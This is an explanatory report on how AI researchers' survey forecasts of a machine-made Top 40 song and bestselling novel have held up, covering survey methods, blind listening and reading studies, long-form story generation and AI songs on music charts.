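# AI researchers' forecasts of a machine-made hit song and bestselling novel, and how they have held up

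## What AI researchers were asked about songs and novels, and what they forecast

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring poll in which machine-learning researchers estimate when computers will be able to do particular tasks. Most of the tasks are technical or practical, such as folding laundry or proving a publishable theorem. A few involve popular art, including making a song good enough for the US Top 40 and writing fiction good enough for the New York Times bestseller list. In the first round, in 2016, the typical answer was about ten years for the song and a little over thirty for the book. The forecast date for the song has now arrived, while the date for the book is nominally two decades away.

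AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs ESPAI with academic collaborators and sends it to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 round had 352 respondents. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues later contacted all of them again for their own survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 738 respondents in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. The sample grew mainly because the organisers widened the pool from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to six publication venues. About 15% of the people they reached in 2023 replied, for a reward of $50 each.

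Only a small fraction of respondents considered any one task. In 2023 each respondent saw four of the 39 tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. If the earlier rounds also gave each person four tasks, out of the 32 then on the list, the 2022 figures rest on about 90 answers per task and the 2016 figures on fewer than 50. These counts are rough, but they are a reason not to treat a 2016 median as accurate to the exact year.

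### The wording

The wording has barely changed between rounds. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the questionnaire for the second round, the Top 40 milestone reads: "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40." An extra sentence specifies that the system "should output the complete song as an audio file", so sheet music or lyrics would not count.

The imitation milestone is to produce "a song that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", such as one that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift". The bestseller milestone is to write "a novel or short story" that is "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list".

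AI Impacts also told respondents to estimate when a task would become feasible, meaning that one of the "best resourced labs" could get it done within a year. It told them to ignore whether any lab would want to do so.

That definition supports a feasibility reading, in which AI reaches the milestone once it can produce work of the required quality, even if nobody releases the song or publishes the novel. The mention of short stories also supports this reading. The bestseller list ranks books by sales, and a short story seldom appears there on its own, so the reference to the list makes most sense as a standard of quality.

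Neither list measures quality. Many songs as good as the number 30 hit never chart, and a famous name can help a weak one up the chart. There is no agreed standard for "good enough", and an actual entry is the only thing an outsider can check without dispute. This is the reason for the placement reading, under which AI reaches the milestone only when an AI-made work appears on the named list. AI Impacts did not say which chart it meant by "the US Top 40", but the obvious candidate is the top 40 of the Hot 100, Billboard's main US singles chart, which combines streams, radio play and sales.

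People who summarise the survey easily switch between a work being good enough to make the Top 40 or the bestseller list and a work actually making it. The abstract of the original paper on the 2016 round shortened the bestseller item to "writing a bestselling book". In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review of the forecasts for Asterisk, the writer Scott Alexander listed a novel that "becomes an NYT best-seller", which requires it to make the list, but a couple of lines earlier he kept "good enough to reach" for the Top 40 song. Grace and colleagues' own short labels preserve the original sense by referring to songs that "can hit" the Top 40 and a story that "could land" on the list.

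The imitation milestone mostly avoids this problem. It doesn't refer to a list, and a listening test could show whether it has been met, though the testers would still have to decide who counts as an experienced listener and which artist to imitate.

### How much human help?

It is also unclear whether a song counts as composed by AI if a person wrote the prompts, threw away most of the results and kept the best. Almost every song or book made with AI involves a person doing this.

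AI Impacts did not say whether a person could help the machine. The same questionnaire specifies "unaided machines" in its question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that beat human workers at every task, but the list of tasks has no such condition. In 2023 the organisers added seven tasks, including building a payment website and wiring a house, and wrote a phrase such as "without more input from humans" into most of them. They left the song and novel tasks unchanged. I suspect many readers would say the older tasks lack such a phrase probably because nobody in 2016 was thinking about prompt-writing. One could also argue that those tasks allow some human input, since the organisers evidently knew how to exclude it.

 

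A work is AI-generated if its finished audio or text comes mainly from a model, even if a person wrote the prompts and chose among the outputs. It is AI-assisted if people wrote or performed substantial parts and a model supplied the rest. The Top 40 milestone requires the system to output the complete song as an audio file, so a track with a human singer over a machine-made backing is AI-assisted and falls short. The bestseller milestone has no equivalent requirement. A novel that a model drafted and an editor heavily rewrote falls between the two categories, and the questionnaire gives no way to decide whether it would count.

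### The 2016 answers

AI Impacts asked each timing question in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The other half estimated the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities framing). AI Impacts' *Automation of music production* (2017) gives the typical 2016 answers for both songs.

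| 2016 answers | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 milestone | 27.5% | 50% | 90% | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Imitation milestone | 60% | 75% | 99% | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The familiar claim that researchers expected a Top 40 song in ten years comes from the right-hand side of this table. Respondents on the left-hand side, who were asked how likely it was within ten years, gave it only 27.5% and did not reach even odds until year 20. The forecast is therefore either 2026 or 2036, depending on which side of the table is used, even though both groups were similar and answered the same question within a month or two. AI Impacts used the later date, writing in its headline that most researchers expected top-quality music from machines by 2036.

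For the imitation milestone, the gap is much smaller and runs the other way, with 60% already at ten years. The forecasts for both song milestones were exactly 5, 10 and 20 years. These round numbers look like quick guesses, so they are weak evidence that the two tasks are equally hard.

Framing affects forecasts about more than songs. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years framing produced systematically later dates in every round. In 2023, respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence in 34 years under that framing and in 17 years under the other. Nobody knows which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so the organisers combine the two.

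They do this by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve F_i(t) gives respondent i's probability that the task will be feasible within t years. The pooled forecast is the plain average of the curves,

F(t) = (1/n) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)],

and the median forecast is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. For the bestseller milestone in 2016 that year was 2049.

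### The later rounds

Grace and colleagues presented the task medians for 2022 and 2023 as points on charts. Their text and statistical tests fix the following.

| Milestone | 2016 median | Shift from 2022 to 2023, with 95% interval | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 2026 (fixed-probabilities half) | 2.6 years earlier (1.2 later to 6.5 earlier) | by 2033 |
| Imitation | 2026 (fixed-probabilities half) | 2.4 years earlier (0.5 later to 5.2 earlier) | by 2028 |
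| Bestseller | 2049 (both halves pooled) | 6.1 years earlier (2.4 to 9.7 earlier) | by 2033 |

The 2028 date comes from the study's preprint, in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) named the imitation song among the milestones with at least an even chance of being reached by then. The 2033 dates are upper limits, because the preprint lists the six tasks that respondents put more than ten years away, and neither the Top 40 song nor the bestseller is among them. In the 2023 ranking, the imitation song comes first, followed some way later by the Top 40 song and then the bestseller.

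The shifts in the middle column compare only respondents who had the fixed-probabilities framing, and they are trimmed means, which drop the most extreme answers before averaging. For both songs, the interval includes zero, so the change could be noise. The bestseller, by contrast, had the largest shift of the 32 tasks that appeared in both years. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and very likely contributed to that shift, although the survey cannot show the cause.

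A change in who answered the survey is a less likely explanation. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two original conferences with those from the four new venues, and the two groups' median forecasts differed by less than half a year for all three creative milestones.

Since 2016, the forecast for a machine-made bestseller has moved from 2049 to 2033 or sooner. Most forecasts moved the other way. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the first round, 15 had forecasts that moved later and only three had forecasts that moved earlier.

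### A survey that asked about placement

In late 2019, between the first two rounds of ESPAI, a different team put similar questions to the same research community. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors and used 296 of the replies in their forecasts. Each respondent saw three milestones, and each milestone received an average of 36.5 forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues changed the wording to a song that "reaches the US Top 40" and a novel that "reaches the New York Times best-seller list", dropping "good enough" and the short story. They also asked respondents when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", instead of when it would become feasible, so that anyone could later check objectively whether a forecast had come true. In effect, theirs is the only survey that asked directly about reaching the charts or the best-seller list, and it had no item on imitation.

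The median forecast for the bestseller was 2034. Zhang and colleagues compared this with 2059 for the 2016 respondents, almost 25 years later, and suggested that recent advances in language models might explain the change. Respondents had also become more optimistic about the Top 40 song. The new bestseller target looks harder than the old one, because someone has to want to write the book with AI, publish it and sell it. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if people expect the harder target sooner than others had expected the easier one, beliefs really have changed.

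There are two reasons for caution. First, in separate tests of each milestone, the 2016 and 2019 samples differed significantly on only three, and neither the song nor the novel was among them. With about 36 answers per milestone, even a gap of 25 years can be partly luck. Second, making a chart or bestseller list is not always harder than matching the quality of the works on it. A song could chart because listeners are curious about a machine-made record, or because a well-known name is on the cover, without being as good as the hits around it.

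### Why the 2016 bestseller forecast has three dates

For the 2016 forecast of the bestseller, the original paper gives 2049, Zhang and colleagues give 2059 and Alexander's table gives 2046, although all three describe the same respondents.

The dates 2049 and 2059 most likely differ because the two papers pooled the forecasts differently. The original paper averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each person's forecasts, then used the median shape and scale parameters to draw a single group curve. They preferred this method because it is less sensitive to outliers and, they argued, tends to give more accurate forecasts.

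The choice of method can shift the date. Suppose three respondents put the chance of a bestseller by 2049 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so averaging puts the median forecast at 2049. Following the middle respondent instead gives a later date, because that respondent is only at 40% in 2049 and the 90% answer no longer pulls the result forward.

No source explains the 2046 date. It is exactly 30 years after the survey, and the 2026 date that Asterisk printed for each song is exactly ten years after it. Both dates match the fixed-probabilities answers that AI Impacts published, so 2046 is probably the raw median from the half of the sample that gave those answers, without curve-fitting. None of the three dates is wrong, but a verdict that depends on the difference between them would be weak.

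### Early attempts to grade the forecasts

A common way to grade forecasts of this kind is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, averaged over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²,

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

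In 2016, respondents gave a Top 40 song by AI within ten years a 27.5% chance. If AI missed the milestone, the forecast's squared error is 0.275², or about 0.08, which is very good. If AI reached it, the error is 0.725², or about 0.53, which is poor. The same forecast can therefore look very good on the placement reading and poor on the feasibility reading.

Patrick Levermore applied this method to the 2016 milestones and got an overall score of 0.21, slightly better than the score for forecasting 50% every time. The overall score is a poor measure of the forecasts about art, because only three of the 32 equally weighted tasks are creative.

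Alexander's review went through the same milestones, listing the year AI reached each one beside the year researchers had forecast. Some forecasts were close. For example, both years were 2023 for the high-school history essay. Alexander marked the Top 40 song, the Taylor Swift song and the bestseller with a cross, meaning AI had not yet produced them. These crosses were not evidence for or against the forecasts at that point, because the forecast years were 2026, 2026 and 2046 respectively. The review also came before music generators such as Suno and Udio were widely available, and before the first AI-generated song entered the Hot 100.

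In 2022, respondents expected several milestones to take years longer when AI had already met them, which makes it harder to credit the researchers with foresight. Alexander's table dates the writing of simple Python code to 2021. Zhang and colleagues count the poker milestone as met in 2019 and the Atari milestone, which required beating professional testers at every game, as met in March 2020. All of these stayed on the questionnaire in 2022 and 2023 because the organisers kept every old task, whether or not they thought AI had achieved it. In the 2023 ranking, respondents placed the Atari milestone after the Top 40 song.

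Part of this may be an artefact of the survey. The form had no box for "already done", so a respondent who thought so could only write in a zero, and some may have read the tasks more strictly than the people who later marked them as met. Still, the answers suggest that many respondents were not following progress outside their own area. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors involved. Those factors hardly matter for a question about laundry, but they may matter more than the technical ones for whether a song reaches a music chart or a novel reaches a bestseller list.

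## Whether listeners and readers can tell AI work from human work

The closest evidence on the feasibility reading comes from blind tests, in which people listen to or read AI and human work without knowing which is which. Researchers have run quite a few, but most address an easier question than the ones in ESPAI.

### From a prompt to a full song

In 2020 a system called Jukebox could already produce whole songs with singing, but the sound was poor and generating it took hours (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, 2026). Tools the public could use came a few years later. Suno came out in 2023, and Udio was available by August 2024, when *SONICS* (2024) tested people on Udio's songs. Both turn a short written prompt into a full song with vocals. Suno says more than 100 million people have tried it (Scientific American, *AI music is booming,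 and the player piano saw it coming*).

Neither company published a technical report, so outsiders have to infer the general method from open models such as *YuE* (2025). The user gives YuE lyrics and tags for the song's structure. A separate program, called a codec, compresses audio into a sequence of tokens. In training, YuE learns to predict the next token from the lyrics and the tokens so far, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. It predicts the singing and the accompaniment as separate tracks, and the codec turns the finished sequence into up to five minutes of music. In many newer systems, a language model sketches the whole song and a second model fills in the acoustic detail.

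Developers also increasingly train these systems on people's preferences, because listeners can recognise a weak melody or a garbled lyric more easily than engineers can define one. Of the 25 song generators from 2025 and 2026 that Modrzejewski and colleagues list, 11 were trained partly on preferences or similar rewards. It is not known whether Suno and Udio do the same. Because both companies are secretive, researchers who run listening studies can at best name the version they tested, and cannot explain why one version fools people more than another.

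### Whether listeners notice

The best-known figure comes from the French streaming service Deezer (2025), which commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries. Each participant heard three tracks, two AI-generated and one human-made, and had to judge which were fully AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97% couldn't tell the difference.

That figure includes everyone who got even one of the three tracks wrong, as The Verge explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right only one time in eight, a failure rate of about 88%.

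The 97% figure is worse than guessing would produce, which suggests that these particular tracks misled people. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Perhaps a recording that old sounded odd enough to pass for AI. The survey used only three tracks, and Deezer did not say which generator made the two AI ones, so it is weak evidence about AI music in general.

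Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a much more careful experiment. They collected Suno songs that users posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, so their sample mixes several versions of the generator. Some posts were tagged for human-written lyrics or uploaded audio, which means the pool also included AI-assisted songs. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of music by independent artists, which predates Suno.

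Each participant heard four test pairs, each with one AI song and one human song. Two pairs were random, and two consisted of songs that a computer model had rated as very similar. A fifth pair was an attention check that paired the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with a song whose first line says that it is not human. The researchers excluded anyone who did not reach the check, failed it, or already knew one of the test songs, which left 308 of the 653 people who had logged on.

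Listeners asked to pick the AI song from a random pair were right 53% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% when the songs had lyrics. A difference in genre, such as between metal and electronic music, probably hides the subtler clues, while two songs of the same kind differ mainly in the things that give AI away. Listeners were right more often if they commented on the voice, the sound or the production, had played an instrument for more than ten years, or already knew about AI music.

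These percentages leave out answers that didn't pick a song. In 43% of cases, participants answered that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. None of these answers was right, since each pair contained exactly one AI song. With them included, participants got 34% of the questions right. Outside an experiment, nobody tells listeners that one of two songs must be AI, so the 34% figure is probably closer to everyday listening.

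Detection also depends heavily on the generator. In *SONICS*, people judged 25-second clips and correctly identified 82% of those from Suno v3.5 as AI-made, but only 23% of those from Udio 32. Suno's vocals often sounded mechanical at the time. Both versions date from 2024. Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment used newer songs, but Scientific American pointed out that a more advanced Suno model was available by the time they released their results. All of these figures therefore probably overstate how well people would do against the generators of late 2026.

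AI music differs from human music in ways that listeners miss. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 361,000 tracks, including music from ten generators, and found recurring traces such as unidiomatic chord progressions and passages no human could physically play. Software can use such traces to flag a song. They hardly matter for the Top 40 milestone, because a song can reach the required quality and still be recognisably artificial, as plenty of electronic pop is.

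### Liking a song, and hearing a hit

A song that nobody spots as AI may still be dull. Most human songs would pass a detection test, but very few are good enough for the Top 40. The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) similarly argues that passing such a test shows that music conforms to a style but is little evidence of its musical value.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), one group of participants rated 76 AI songs without being told who had composed them. Songs that sounded more human to them were also better liked, with a strong correlation of 0.78. It isn't clear whether sounding human makes a song more enjoyable or whether people assume that a song they enjoy is by a human. Songs made with Suno sounded more human than those made with Stable Audio, another generator.

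Figueiredo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Grötschla and colleagues generated AI songs to match the descriptions of songs by independent artists. Participants generally preferred the AI versions, which is a stronger result than being unable to tell them apart. But the human songs came from the same free collection that Figueiredo and colleagues used, and most of them had little chance of becoming hits.

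None of these studies compared AI songs with current Top 40 songs, which would be the obvious way to test the milestone. The developers of Qwen-Music, a 2026 system, reported blind tests with experts, but those compared it only with the best commercial AI generators.

One can still reasonably argue that AI has met the standard. The milestone requires only one good enough song, and users generate enormous numbers of songs and keep the ones they like. If a typical AI song is about as good as a typical song by an independent artist, the best of millions should be far better. But hits may depend on something rarer, such as an original hook, which generators tuned to the same average taste would seldom produce. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that training on preferences can make a model's output less varied. On balance, the argument for feasibility seems stronger because so many attempts can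 make up for a low success rate, but it is an inference that no listening test has confirmed.

Blind tests also exclude the influence of audiences' beliefs about who or what made a work. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of the psychological research, describes several studies in which people liked music less when they believed AI had made it, though the effect did not always appear. Such a prejudice could keep a song off the charts regardless of its quality.

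### Imitating a particular artist

No available study tests the full imitation milestone, with experienced listeners and a complete song in the style of a named artist.

*From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) reports a test of whether listeners could tell a composer's melodies from machine-made ones. One of the two researchers, a composer, trained a small melody generator on 16 of the composer's own vocal works. Then 71 people with musical training heard short melodies by the generator alone, by the generator with the composer's revisions, and by the composer alone. Their answers for the first two were close to random. They misjudged even the composer's own melodies 54.7% of the time, only somewhat better than the 67% error rate expected from guessing among three options. However, these were bare melodies, without a singer or production.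 The listeners were also asked who had made each melody, not whether it sounded like this composer, whom few of them can have known well.

*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) reports a test in which 20 people with at least 11 years of musical education heard a piece by Beethoven and a machine-made one. Nine thought the Beethoven was the human piece, nine thought the machine-made one was, and two were unsure. The paper treats the even split as strong evidence that experts can't tell the two apart, but 18 decisions are far too few to show that. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 74%, and the test used only one pair of pieces.

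A convincing Taylor Swift song would also need a convincing Taylor Swift voice, which seems to be within reach. In *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025), Salvi, Koops and Quinton, who work for Universal Music Group, describe "highly realistic singing voice deepfakes" as a serious threat to artists. They tested software that identifies the imitated singer, but did not test whether fans can hear the difference.

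If anything, the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues is a reason not to declare this milestone met. Listeners were best at telling AI songs from human ones when the two songs were similar and when the listeners had long musical experience, and the milestone requires both conditions. However, ordinary users of a consumer product made the AI songs, up to early 2025, and none of the well-resourced labs that ESPAI refers to has published an attempt.

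### Blind tests of fiction

For fiction, the most informative experiment is by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author, a method the researchers call in-context prompting. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on everything the author had published.

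Judges then saw one human and one AI excerpt, without labels, and chose the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. The table gives the estimated share of choices that went to the AI excerpt.

| Readers | Style, prompted AI | Quality, prompted AI | Style, fine-tuned AI | Quality, fine-tuned AI |
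|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Theirs is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that go to AI, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²,

so the ratio of 8.16 for style among trained readers corresponds to 74%, or a little under three choices in four. The figures for prompted AI in the table come from converting the published ratios in this way.

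Trained readers clearly preferred human writing to prompted AI, while general readers slightly preferred the AI on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI. Trained readers' preference for it on quality was modest, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 63%. General readers agreed very little with one another, so their 70% reflects a tendency across many different tastes, not a consensus. Their views probably matter more for the bestseller list than those of trained readers, since they are closer to the people who buy most books.

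The human competitors were imitating someone else, which limits the comparison, because a talented young novelist who writes a mediocre imitation of Atwood may still write very well in their own style. The instructions also detailed what should happen in each excerpt, so neither side had to invent a story. On the other hand, all three models date from 2024 and are now several generations old, so AI could well do better in a repeat with current models.

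In a later New York Times quiz, more than 86,000 readers compared short passages, and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who regard it as independent support. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that it asked AI to choose a piece of strong human writing and then write its own version. The AI again had a human original to work from, and it also chose the passages it was compared with. Anyone could take part, and some readers must have recognised the better-known passages. Under these conditions, a 54% preference is best read as roughly even.

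Labels affect readers as well as listeners. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, sometimes without labels and sometimes with true or false ones. Participants favoured whatever they believed a human had written. AI models acting as judges had the same bias. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion to the Chakrabarty study, many writers who learned that they had preferred AI text said they no longer trusted themselves to recognise it.

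### From excerpts to whole novels

A 450-word excerpt can show that a model has mastered an author's voice, but not whether it can build a plot, develop characters over 300 pages or make an ending feel earned. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that models could not yet balance coherence, theme and plot over thousands of words unaided, but expected that ability to be "merely a matter of time". They also point out that people write novels piece by piece too, so a person could steer a model through a whole book one excerpt at a time. That is true, but the person would still have to do much of the hardest work.

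Some evidence suggests that AI stories still differ from human ones in plot. *StoryScope* (2026) took 10,272 prompts, each with a story by a human author and stories by five AI models, and described every story by its narrative choices instead of its wording. A classifier could still separate human from AI stories very accurately after the researchers had edited the style. The AI stories resembled each other, while the human ones made rarer choices. This fits with the success of fine-tuned excerpts, for which researchers had supplied the content, so only the style was left to judge. The differences don't mean that the AI stories were worse, and a commercial bestseller can have a very conventional plot.

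The bestseller milestone also accepts a short story, so a model doesn't need to write 300 pages to meet it. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for short stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used an AI judge to look for contradictions, such as a character whose name changes. GPT-5 did best, with about 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, against 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than 3 for the weakest systems. The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length.

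Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, extended the test to 100,000 words, the length of a full novel. Models already have trouble writing 10,000 words in one go. Only 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of that length, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Wan and Chen's system writes an outline and then one chapter at a time. After each chapter, the model updates a structured list of each character's situation, what has happened, and which plot threads are unresolved, such as an unexplained clue. It can also search earlier chapters and correct them. With this method, neither consistency nor quality fell noticeably between 10,000 and 100,000 words.

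This is the most direct test of book-length coherence so far, but AI judges did the scoring, and their counts of contradictions vary enormously. A 100,000-word novel would contain about one contradiction at GPT-5's rate in the test by Li and colleagues, but more than sixty at the rates Wan and Chen report for their system at 10,000 words. Newer models are very unlikely to have become that much worse, so the difference probably comes mainly from how strict the judges were. Wan and Chen also found that an AI judge overlooks many errors when it reads a whole book, which makes long books look better than they are. They therefore had the judge report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking those words against everything before them.

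People have checked the AI judges only on a small scale. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers went through 36 stories and confirmed four of the eight types of error the judge had flagged. They also found one type it had missed. The AI evaluators did better in the checks in *From Personas to Plot* (2026), which used stories of 20 and 100 pages.

*Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) came closest to testing human judgments of whole books, using AI-generated books averaging 49,000 words. Raters scored five random passages from each book and then answered questions about the book as a whole. They rated coherence and fluency above 4 out of 5 but agreed with one another very little, which the paper attributes partly to the books' length, because it made the stories hard to follow. None of these experiments had readers finish a complete AI novel and compare it, without labels, with a published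 human one.

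## AI-made songs on the music charts

AI songs have reached number one on several charts since 2025, but reaching number one on a small chart can require far fewer listeners than reaching number 60 on a large one. If the forecast of a hit song requires an actual chart placement, only the top 40 of the Hot 100 counts. The other charts show how close AI music has come and how much people still contribute to the songs that succeed.

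### What a chart position measures

Billboard ranks the Hot 100 by a weekly US score. In simplified form,

score = a × paid streams + b × free streams + c × radio audience + d × sales.

Billboard gives more weight to streams by paying subscribers than to free streams with adverts. It lowered the ratio from 3 to 1 to 2.5 to 1 in January 2026, so a free stream now counts for 40% of a paid one, according to Particle News' *YouTube to pull data from Billboard as chart rules shift*. YouTube wanted all streams to count equally and stopped supplying data for Billboard's charts that month, The Express Tribune reported. The loss of YouTube's data probably hurts songs that spread mainly through video, as many AI songs do.

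Even the lowest places on the Hot 100 require a large audience. In 2024, "Heat Stick", by two members of the Los Angeles rap group Shoreline Mafia, reached number 98 with 6.5 million US streams in a week and little radio play or sales, according to a Billboard article reposted by Radio X. Downloads are now a small part of the market. When "Choosin' Texas" sold 12,000 copies in a week in early 2026, Thompson (2026), writing for NPR, called that unusually many, even though the song was competing for first place.

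Billboard also publishes dozens of smaller charts, some of which count only downloads in one genre. About a thousand sales are enough to appear on Country Digital Song Sales, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). According to the blog AI Musicpreneur, one AI song reached first place there with roughly 3,000 sales. At about a dollar a download, a small group of fans could buy that position for about $3,000. There is no evidence that anyone did, but when a few thousand purchases can decide a chart, topping it is a very poor indication of whether a song could reach the US Top 40.

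### From Germany to Korea

The table lists the main cases in order. The last column matters because the Top 40 milestone requires a song that AI composed and output as complete audio.

| Song or act | Best position | Tool | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Verknallt in einen Talahon" (2024) | 48, German singles chart | Udio | Lyrics |
| Xania Monet (2025) | 3, Hot Gospel Songs | Suno | Lyrics |
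| "Walk My Walk" (2025) | 1, Country Digital Song Sales | Unknown | Unknown |
| "Let Me Be" (2026) | 1, US Afrobeats Songs | Unknown | Unknown |
| "Like a Prayer" version (2026) | 2, ARIA's Australian singles chart | Unknown | Existing song, production |
| "Rubberz" (2026) | 58, Hot 100 | Treblo | Disputed |
| "The Adult I Dreamed Of" (2026) | 1, Melon Top 100 (South Korea) | Suno, for the vocals | Lyrics, songwriting, editing |

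"Verknallt in einen Talahon" is a comic song by the German producer Butterbro, who wrote the lyrics and used Udio to generate the vocals and music. It entered the main German chart in August 2024, within months of Udio's launch and well before any AI song reached the main US chart.

In 2025 several AI acts appeared on Billboard's genre charts. The Mississippi poet Telisha Jones writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, a virtual singer, and uses Suno for the rest. "Walk My Walk", by a virtual country singer called Breaking Rust, got much more attention because it reached number one, though only on the small download chart. Its creator had not come forward when Mixmag Asia's *AI-generated track hits number 1 US Billboard singles chart* appeared, so outsiders cannot say how much of it a person wrote. The song did have some following, with more than 150,000 TikTok videos using it.

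The success of "Let Me Be", by an act called The Second Voice, is harder to dismiss because it lasted too long for a single burst of purchases to explain. World Music Views' *Ayra Starr Lands Highest Debut But AI-Generated Tracks Lead Billboard U.S. Afrobeats* (2026) reports that by late June the song had spent 17 weeks on Billboard's U.S. Afrobeats chart, including eight consecutive weeks at number one. But Afrobeats is still a small part of American listening, and a song can lead its chart for months without coming near the Top 40.

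The Australian case had a broader audience. A local producer made a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI vocals and drums. It peaked at number two on the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) chart for Australian singles in May 2026 and was still fourth in late August, after 16 weeks in the top 20, according to *Australia bans AI-generated music* (McGuirk, 2026). The record is weak evidence about composition, because the tune and words were already a worldwide hit in 1989, but it shows that many people will keep playing a record with an artificial singer.

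"The Adult I Dreamed Of" is the biggest success so far. On 13 November 2026 it reached number one on Melon, South Korea's largest streaming platform, and was still there a week later. The song came out in June under the name MEOMURU and spread as background music for short videos. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) attributes part of its appeal to its lyrics about how adulthood differs from what children imagine, which resonated with listeners in their 30s and 40s.

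Two experienced producers, Lee Yong-seok and Choi Seong-hyeok, wrote those lyrics, planned the song and edited it. They used Suno for the vocals and disclosed this in the album description. The newspaper calls the track AI-generated, but it is closer to AI-assisted because people did so much of the songwriting. It would probably not meet the Top 40 milestone even if it had the same success in the United States, unless one thinks the singing is most of what makes a hit.

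### The "Rubberz" dispute

"Rubberz" is the only song in the table that reached the Hot 100. Fenix Flexin, one of the two rappers on "Heat Stick", released it in early June 2026 with the producer Purps On The Beat. It is a synthesiser-heavy dance track sung in a vaguely British voice, unlike his usual rap. Some listeners suspected AI from the snippets he posted before the release, but he spent two months denying that AI had made the song. He said he had improvised it in the studio, as Stereogum reported in *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026).

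In late July another producer, Medasin, published a detailed analysis on social media that focused on Treblo, a music generator that had been called Sonauto until two days before "Rubberz" came out. One of Fenix Flexin's early snippets had "Sonauto" in its file name. Medasin also used Treblo to reproduce the song's vocal style, and it produced lyrics and sounds very similar to those in "Rubberz".

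Fenix Flexin replied by posting the song's stems, the separate recordings of voice, drums and other parts that a producer mixes together. Stems are usually good evidence of a studio recording. Medasin answered that software can split any finished track into stems, and that Fenix Flexin had done this to Treblo's output and added his own voice. Fenix Flexin deleted the post hours later, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Responds To Viral Breakdown Claiming "Rubberz" Is "Fully" AI-Generated* (2026).

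On 3 August Treblo released a program that detects its own songs. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that the program rated "Rubberz" "Very likely Treblo" when the site's staff uploaded it. Treblo says the program's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. The same day its co-founder, Ryan Tremblay, said that the song's popular sound had apparently come from Treblo's model. Treblo benefits from being credited with a hit, and the error rate is its own figure, so neither the rating nor Tremblay's statement would settle the matter alone. However, the file name also points to Treblo, and that name was public before the company had any hit to claim.

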